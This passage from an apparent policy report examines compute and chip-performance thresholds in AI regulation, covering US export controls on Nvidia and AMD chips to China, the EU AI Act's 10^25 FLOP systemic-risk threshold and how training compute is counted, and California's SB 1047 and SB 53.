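By 2024 the US government was also worried about where chips went after export. The 2023 revision had already extended licence requirements to dozens more countries, after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It divided countries into three groups: eighteen close allies had largely unrestricted access to AI chips, China and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred, and most of the rest, including India, Switzerland and Singapore, faced national caps.

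BIS expressed these caps in total processing performance (TPP), so the limits no longer applied only to individual chips. The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count toward the cap. The rule also controlled exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, using a training compute threshold like those in later AI laws.

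Companies would have had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and American allies. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, which left exporters unsure for 18 months whether some of its provisions still applied.

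This uncertainty affected Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that selling advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent requires a licence, wherever that company is located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump administration officials disputed whether the rules had ever contained a gap.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 permission

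On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its link rate or a combination of the two. This fixed the weakness of the 2023 limits, but the government did it by writing to one company instead of changing the published test. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

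The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed an arrangement to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October.

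In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200. Loveless puts the government's share of the sales at 25 percent in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

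These limits also follow existing products. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X. The MI325X is only 1 percent below the limit. AMD launched it in 2024, before the limit existed, so the government fitted the limit to the chip.

The January rule is much harder to satisfy with a chip designed for the purpose. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China may not exceed half of shipments to American customers. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would therefore have an allowance of zero. Applicants must also explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, whereas the 2022 rule relied on the manufacturer's brochure.

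### The rules in December 2026

The limits on processing performance and density still determine which chips need a licence for China, and BIS reviews applications under the January policy. In November 2026 BIS added a threshold for computing power that companies rent.

Chinese companies that could not import chips have been able to use them over the internet in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had 2.7 times that much.

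The counting rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips across two linked buildings. But a customer could rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators without any of them passing the threshold on that customer's account alone. Computing power split this way is less useful for training one large model, which needs fast connections, but works well for running many copies of a finished model.

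The rule took effect on November 19. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the data-centre rule. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

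### Obeying the rule or defeating it

Nvidia defends its China chips by arguing that a limit defines what companies may sell. This argument is legally sound. BIS responded to the A800 and H800 by changing its test and did not accuse Nvidia of breaking it. BIS also wrote in 2023 that it wanted to restrict trade only as far as security required, without impairing civilian trade. That policy allows a company to sell a weaker chip to a Chinese online shop.

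Supporters of sales also argue that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a January 2026 statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology (quoted in ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

The opposing argument is that BIS chose the wrong metrics. In 2022 it aimed to limit China's capacity to develop advanced AI, yet the H800 had all of the H100's processing performance. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

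Both arguments can be right, because a company can comply fully with a badly chosen test. The two generations of chips also show how much the choice of metric matters. The H800 met the first rule without losing any processing performance, while the H20 needed 85 percent less than the H100 to meet the second. The 2023 limits therefore held back training much more, but they did little to restrict running trained models because they ignored memory.

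### Faster than a legislature, slower than a chip designer

BIS replaced its first test for AI chips after 12 months. California's 50,000-consumer threshold lasted three years after taking effect, and changing it took a statewide vote. In May 2025 the EU proposed raising the GDPR's 250-employee limit, but the change was still not final in late November 2026. Over the same period, the US government allowed sales of the H20 again, created a way for the H200 to be sold and extended its controls to rented computing power.

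BIS can move quickly because US export law exempts its rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider comments first. The agency argued in 2023 that a six-month delay to the first rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Legislatures setting thresholds for privacy or platforms rarely face that problem, because companies cannot stockpile exemptions before a law takes effect.

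Issuing rules quickly has caused problems. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the first rule only after it was in force. Several objected that the speed formula was ambiguous, and BIS agreed and rewrote it, but exporters had already spent a year applying the unclear version. Nvidia took its H20 write-off because of a ban that the government reversed within months. The November 2026 rule also took effect before the end of its comment period in January 2027, and according to BIS (2026) the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A specialist quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

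Nvidia adapted to the rules faster than the government revised them. The A800 was available a month after the first rule, and BIS took a year to stop it. The H20's specifications were public about three weeks after BIS announced the second rule, and the government took almost a year and a half to restrict the chip. The conditions of January 2026 are better protection than faster revisions would be, because they remove the reason to design a special chip.

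## The EU AI Act: 10^25 operations of training compute

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which AI models face its heaviest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at full speed would need about 320 years to do that much arithmetic. The Act defines systemic risk as a danger specific to the most capable models that could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale.

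### A number from the last weeks of negotiation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By autumn 2023 the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states were in their final talks and could not agree on how to regulate the large models behind products like ChatGPT. On November 10 the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for these models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

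Four weeks later the negotiators reached a compromise. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes a text that automatically classified every model above 10^25 FLOPs as "systemic" and listed criteria for adding others in an annex. The final Act replaced the automatic classification with a rebuttable presumption.

The Commission told journalists that it chose the figure to capture the leading models of the time, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. It also said that lawmakers had not considered whether the figure would apply to particular models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile because only a few models were at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs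 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for the first Gemini Ultra. The threshold is the nearest power of ten below both. The US government had fitted its first chip limits to the A100 in much the same way, but the A100's specifications were public, while OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute.

One early objection was that the threshold was too high. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) wrote on December 9, the day after the political agreement, that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. A year later, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still said that a handful of companies developed such models, and put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros.

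The drafters expected the figure to change. Recital 111 of the Act's preamble calls it an "initial threshold" and describes training compute as one of several ways to approximate what a model can do.

### What the presumption brings

Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's website, the provider of a model with systemic risk, usually its developer, must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Developers who release a model free of charge under an open-source licence can skip some of the paperwork, unless the model is classed as having systemic risk.

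The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

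The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It used a similar power under the Digital Markets Act to designate iPadOS, which fell below that law's numerical thresholds, on qualitative grounds.

### Working out a model's training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, explain how to estimate training compute. They aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. One method starts from the hardware:

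training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its peak speed. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, and an H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

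10,000 × 7,776,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

The model's training compute is three times the threshold, which it passed on day 30. Reaching 10^25 FLOPs took about 7 million chip-hours. That comes to about $14 million at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of its V3 model. Reaching the threshold therefore costs less than it did when the Commission put the cost at tens of millions.

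The other method counts the operations directly. Under the guidelines, the count for a standard language model is six times the number of parameters (the values the model learns) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). The six comes from about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to correct the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

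6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) rounds the same calculation to 4 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's estimate is 3.8 × 10^25.

The hardware method is easy to apply to a model far above or below the threshold. Near the threshold, the result can depend on the utilisation figure. Training on 3,500 chips instead of 10,000 for the same 90 days gives 9.4 × 10^24 operations at 35 percent utilisation and 1.08 × 10^25 at 40 percent. Before training starts, the company knows how many chips it has but can only predict how efficiently they will run.

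The guidelines accept an estimate of training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A company could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

The EU guidelines count every operation equally, regardless of the bit length of the numbers, whereas the US chip rules adjust for bit length. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers may perform twice as many operations in the same time, and all of them count in full under the EU's method.

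### What goes into the total

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and any later fine-tuning by the same company | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, meaning training examples written by an AI | Yes, including examples the company discards |
| Training existing models whose parameters the company merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
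| Training a larger "parent" model that then teaches the new one | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Tests of the finished model, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Developers often improve a model for months after its main training run. The guidelines treat all this work by the same company, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing training into stages. A model that finishes its main run at 9 × 10^24 operations crosses the threshold if its developer later adds 2 × 10^24 of fine-tuning, even if the model is already on sale.

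*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the rule on synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot separate out the compute behind the part they keep. The Commission responded by counting all the compute, including the compute used to generate discarded data. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. The total is also easier to calculate than the compute for the ten alone.

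### The 10^23 line

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Many small developers would have struggled to tell whether this described their model, so the Commission added a compute threshold in its guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can either generate text or speech or produce images or video from text.

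Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's April 2025 working paper with the later guidelines, shows that the working paper, which was published for comment, used 10^22 operations. The Commission had based that figure on models with about a billion parameters, a size mentioned in the Act's preamble. It later decided that the examples below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The guidelines now describe eight unnamed models, seven of which used about 10^23 operations or more.

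The examples also show why the Commission preferred compute to a count of parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because its training took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, while a model with only 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because it trained on 11 times as much text.

The 10^23 threshold is weaker than the 10^25 one. The guidelines call it an "indicative criterion", and a model that meets it may still fall outside the definition if it does only one job. They give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs purely to transcribe speech. The 10^23 threshold also covers far more models than the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23.

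### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if its training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the changes it made. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the company must notify the Commission.

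A company that does not know how much compute the original model took, and cannot estimate it, must use a fixed number instead. For a systemic-risk model this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^24 FLOPs adapting a model that took 3.8 × 10^25. If it knows the original figure, its limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 and it has no provider duties. If it neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, the same work makes it the provider of a systemic-risk model. According to the industry submission, original developers would disclose their compute to the authorities but not to customers, so some companies could lack the figure in practice. But the Commission acknowledges that few modifications are large enough to meet even the lower limit.

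The rule leaves a gap just below 10^25. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOPs and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The second company is not a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute. The added compute does not count toward the first company's model either, because the first company did not do that work.

The working paper would have closed this gap by adding the two amounts together. The industry submission objected that a tiny change could then make a small firm responsible for a systemic-risk model, and that some developers would avoid minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold. The final guidelines do not include this proposal. The Commission could still designate the combined model individually, but it would first have to know about the model.

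### Notice within two weeks

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. Large training runs need months of planning and reserved chips, so under the guidelines developers should estimate total compute before the main run begins. The company with 10,000 H100s would have to notify the Commission soon after settling its plan, without waiting for day 30. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's development.

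The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

The compute threshold gives regulators earlier warning than any other threshold in this report. A social network must reach 45 million users before the European Commission can act, and an American hospital reports a breach only after losing the records.

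### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, mainly by showing that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores. The Commission then decides whether that evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption of systemic risk into question, the same standard as in the Digital Markets Act. Safety measures do not rebut the presumption, because reducing a risk implies that the model posed one. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

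The law firm commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) predicts that rebutting the presumption will be difficult, because the criteria leave the Commission wide discretion and a company would have to show that various abilities have not appeared in its model and will not appear later. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the 10^25 threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because nothing else in the Act gives an actual cutoff.

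Rebuttal should become easier with time, though. The Commission says that the level of "the most advanced models" rises as AI improves, so the definition of a systemic-risk model moves with the frontier, while the threshold that triggers the presumption has not changed since 2023. According to Epoch AI's summary of its main findings, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. A new model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs would have used 3 percent of that. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

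### Why count compute at all

According to the guidelines, compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but preferable to the alternatives because it is fairly easy to estimate. It also reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three further advantages. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide, governments can restrict access to the chips, and compute can be measured.

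There is also evidence that compute tracks capability. Epoch AI estimated models' undisclosed training compute from their test scores, and checked the method on models whose compute is known. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model near 10^25 on the wrong side of the threshold, but the method easily distinguishes a model at 10^23 from one at 10^26.

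The obvious alternative to a compute threshold is to test a model's abilities directly. The industry submission called this the best approach in principle but supported tests only as an optional alternative for the time being, because models soon reach the top scores on existing tests and there is no standard way to run them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that no set of tests can cover every danger an advanced model might pose. Compute is also known at the planning stage, before there is a model to test.

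### Where compute and capability come apart

The simplest objection to the threshold is that developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same compute. In one case Epoch AI checked, DeepSeek's V2 model took about 10^24 FLOPs to train but performed like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Its successor, V3, came close to the leading American models with roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, about a third of the threshold, as estimated from the parameter and token counts in its technical report.

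More efficient algorithms and cheaper hardware are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. If a given amount of compute yields a more capable model each year, a threshold meant to catch dangerous abilities should fall. If compute becomes so cheap that ordinary companies can afford 10^25 FLOPs, a threshold meant to catch only the leading developers should rise. Recital 111 lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to adjust the threshold, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it.

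Distillation, in which a large model teaches a smaller one, is a clearer weakness because the rule doesn't count the compute used to train the large model. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOPs, uses 10^24 FLOPs to generate private training examples with it, and then trains a smaller model on them with 3 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 4 × 10^24, well under the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a parent trained with ten times the threshold. If the company also sells access to the parent, it has the full duties for that model. If it keeps the parent to itself, its duties are less clear. The guidelines treat internal use as a release when it is "essential" for providing a product to others, and training the model that a company sells might or might not qualify.

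Compute is also hard to count in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of this compute should count, because it changes the model's parameters, but the compute used by helper models to score the answers does not. Outsiders also lose their main way of checking the total, which is to estimate it from test scores. Epoch AI did not use this method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because the relationship between scores and training compute may be different for them.

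Computation used to run a model after training does not count toward the threshold. A model can reason at length before answering, or produce many answers and choose the best, and either can make it more capable without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration, that a capability needing 10^26 FLOPs of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly. The computing capacity available for such use is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity overall.

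Ansari's survey also lists four ways to build a leading model with less training compute than the threshold, drawn from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos. They are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute on each answer. The EU guidelines deal with much of the first three, because a company must count the compute behind any parameters it builds on toward its own total, but they don't address the fourth.

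Some models may be dangerous because of their subject, however little compute their training used. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins, although its training took only 10^24 FLOPs. Designation would be difficult because the Commission's test for a general-purpose model includes whether it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission would have to depart from both of its compute thresholds to cover ESM3.

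Ansari concludes that a training threshold is useful as a first screen but not sufficient regulation on its own. That seems right, and the Act roughly follows this approach. The Commission can designate models that the threshold wrongly excludes, and providers can rebut the classification of models it wrongly includes. Both procedures depend on the Commission having the time and criteria to judge models individually.

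### Thirty-three models and counting

Epoch AI's table from mid-2025 lists 33 publicly announced models, from 12 developers, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOPs to train. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they reached it. Secondary reports from spring 2026 give different counts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives more than 30, while an earlier Tech Jacks Solutions post (2026) gives 12, which may be the number of developers rather than models.

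The true count for late 2026 is certainly higher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two models above the threshold a month in 2024. At that pace there would be around 70 by now, though this rough extrapolation doesn't account for faster growth. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

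Not all of the 33 models have to meet the Act's full requirements yet. Nearly all were released before August 2025, so those on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply. Some were never offered in Europe.

### The campaign for 10^26

Earlier critics had called the threshold too high, but by summer 2025 the complaint was that it was too low. The industry submission asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26, the figure used in American frontier AI laws, ideally before the duties began that August. It argued that 10^25 would cover models less capable than those lawmakers had intended to regulate.

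France and Germany also pressed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France had an interest because the only EU company in Epoch AI's table is the French developer Mistral, whose two models Epoch AI estimates at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly, according to Ansari.

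Raising the threshold to 10^26 then would have excluded most of the 33 models it covered. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of them, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. The excluded models would have included Meta's Llama 3.1 and both Mistral models.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have given the regulator only brief relief. The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets roughly 17 months of growth. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (with a range of 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. By its central projection, 10^26 would soon cover about as many models as 10^25 did in 2025. A regular review, as Erben and colleagues propose, is therefore more valuable than any particular new number.

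Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to supervise the leading models, 10^25 is now too low. If it is to limit the risk from what a model can do, the case for raising the threshold is weaker, because a model does not become safer when others surpass it, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOPs in 2026 can probably do more than GPT-4 could in 2023. The Act's wording better supports raising the threshold, because the Act bases systemic risk on high-impact capabilities, which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models.

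The European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. According to its website, it "must adjust" the threshold when technological developments require it. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act does not specify how large a change makes an adjustment compulsory.

The Commission planned to brief member states about an update on September 18, 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal list of the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold. But the Commission had moved the criteria for designating individual models down the list, as Bertuzzi (2026) also reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. These criteria would help most with the models that a compute threshold misses. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a new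 figure.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, added two prohibitions and gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. They did not change the threshold, and Ansari's September survey still lists 10^25 as in force. The member states' representatives on the AI Board met again on November 18. The topics Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* include a review of technological developments but no proposal for a new threshold.

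### Self-declared figures

There is no public evidence that a company has limited a model's training to stay below 10^25 FLOPs or understated its compute. Epoch AI knows of a few models just under the threshold, including Yi Lightning, Llama 3 70B and Meta's video generator Movie Gen, but they are poor evidence of avoidance. Meta also released Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost four times the threshold. Six of the 33 models above the threshold used between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, and their developers could have avoided the duties by training slightly less, with little loss of performance. Most of those companies made their decisions before the duties applied, however, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how developers will respond now.

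The available data are too imprecise to show whether models bunch just below the threshold. Epoch AI considers even its most confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, so a model it puts at 10^25 operations could have used anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. The exact totals are in the developers' records and in the notices they send to the Commission.

Those notices depend on the companies' honesty. Ansari points out that no government has an independent technical means of checking reported compute. The Commission can demand information and fine a company that fails to notify, but it would have difficulty contradicting a developer who reports 9 × 10^24 operations with a plausible account of its utilisation. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

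In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes. They objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including on compute. The Commission's recent requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic concern safety incidents and how the companies responded. Both companies are so far above 10^25 that a precise count would not change their duties. Verification matters most for smaller developers near the threshold, who have attracted much less attention.

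## US frontier AI laws: compute combined with revenue

American lawmakers also use training compute to identify the most advanced AI models, mostly with a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, ten times the European figure. Several laws and bills add a second, financial test so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. Drafters have tried basing this test on the cost of training one model, a developer's total spending on compute, its annual revenue and its spending on AI development. Their choice determines whether the heaviest duties apply to a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

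### A number that outlived its order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, about six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They also had to report how they protected the model against theft and what their safety tests had found. Because the order counted integer operations too, developers could not avoid the requirements by switching number formats.

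The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, was 10^23 FLOPs, a thousandth of the general threshold. These models need much less compute than chatbots, and the government feared that one might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The protein-design model ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOPs, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. California's later bills did not adopt the lower threshold.

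Companies also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. That takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

The order did not explain where these figures came from. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, and Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, used about half as much by Epoch AI's estimate. The general threshold was therefore an early warning about the next generation of models. It was provisional, and the order required the Commerce Department to define and update it.

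In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for regular reporting, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. By then, California legislators had already borrowed the 10^26 figure.

### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs and any others likely to perform as well. The second group would have included efficient models trained with less compute, but a developer could not have known before training whether its model would qualify. That June, Wiener replaced the performance clause with a cost test. A model now had to exceed 10^26 FLOPs and use computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices.

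The cost test made little difference at 2024 prices. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed, 10^26 FLOPs cost about $140 million. Below about $1.43 an hour, the same training run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer apply to it. The cost test was a safeguard for startups and universities in case this much compute became cheap. It also meant that cheaper computing would raise the compute threshold in practice, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves open whether it should.

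The bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut a covered model down promptly before training it, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex. It also provided for outside audits and a new state agency.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, while small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", as the Kiowa County Press reported. DeepSeek's V3 supported the second point three months later, when it came close to the leading American models with roughly 3 percent of the bill's compute threshold. Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, but covering small models would bring in far more developers, so his two concerns call for opposite changes to the threshold.

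### Advice from the governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom convened a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, advised lawmakers to decide what a rule should achieve and then choose a threshold that fits, but did not recommend a number. It considered compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but thought it should be combined with other measures for most purposes. It was sceptical of general measures of company size, because a company with few employees can build a leading model.

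The group also proposed practical questions for comparing metrics, such as how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how easily it can measure the quantity and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer plans compute before training, so it can tell early whether it will cross a compute threshold. Revenue is easier to measure, but a company knows its annual total only when the year ends. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure at a private laboratory, and private companies need not publish their revenue.

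The report's firmest advice was that lawmakers should be able to update a threshold's value, and replace the metric if it stops working.

### SB 53: from $100 million to $500 million

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was mainly about disclosure. A comparison by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan had dropped some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. In early July 2025, SB 53 applied to anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOPs, with no revenue test. The text changed over the next two months.

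| | Early July 2025 | Committee amendments, July 16 | September 5 text, later enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Annual revenue for full duties | No minimum | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Developers above the compute line but below the revenue line | Not applicable | Exempt | Lighter duties |
| Who could change the definition | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

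The $100 million test came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which wanted "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A later package of concessions raised the threshold to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives one reason for the whole package, "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic, which would have to comply, supported it.

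The package also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The July text defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, but the September text made this definition stricter by lowering the number of people from 100 to 50.

Raising the revenue test probably changed little at first. In mid-2025, Epoch AI put two models above 10^26, and their developers, xAI and Anthropic, both earned far more than $500 million that year, counting the social network that xAI owns. The higher revenue threshold matters more for companies that reach 10^26 later.

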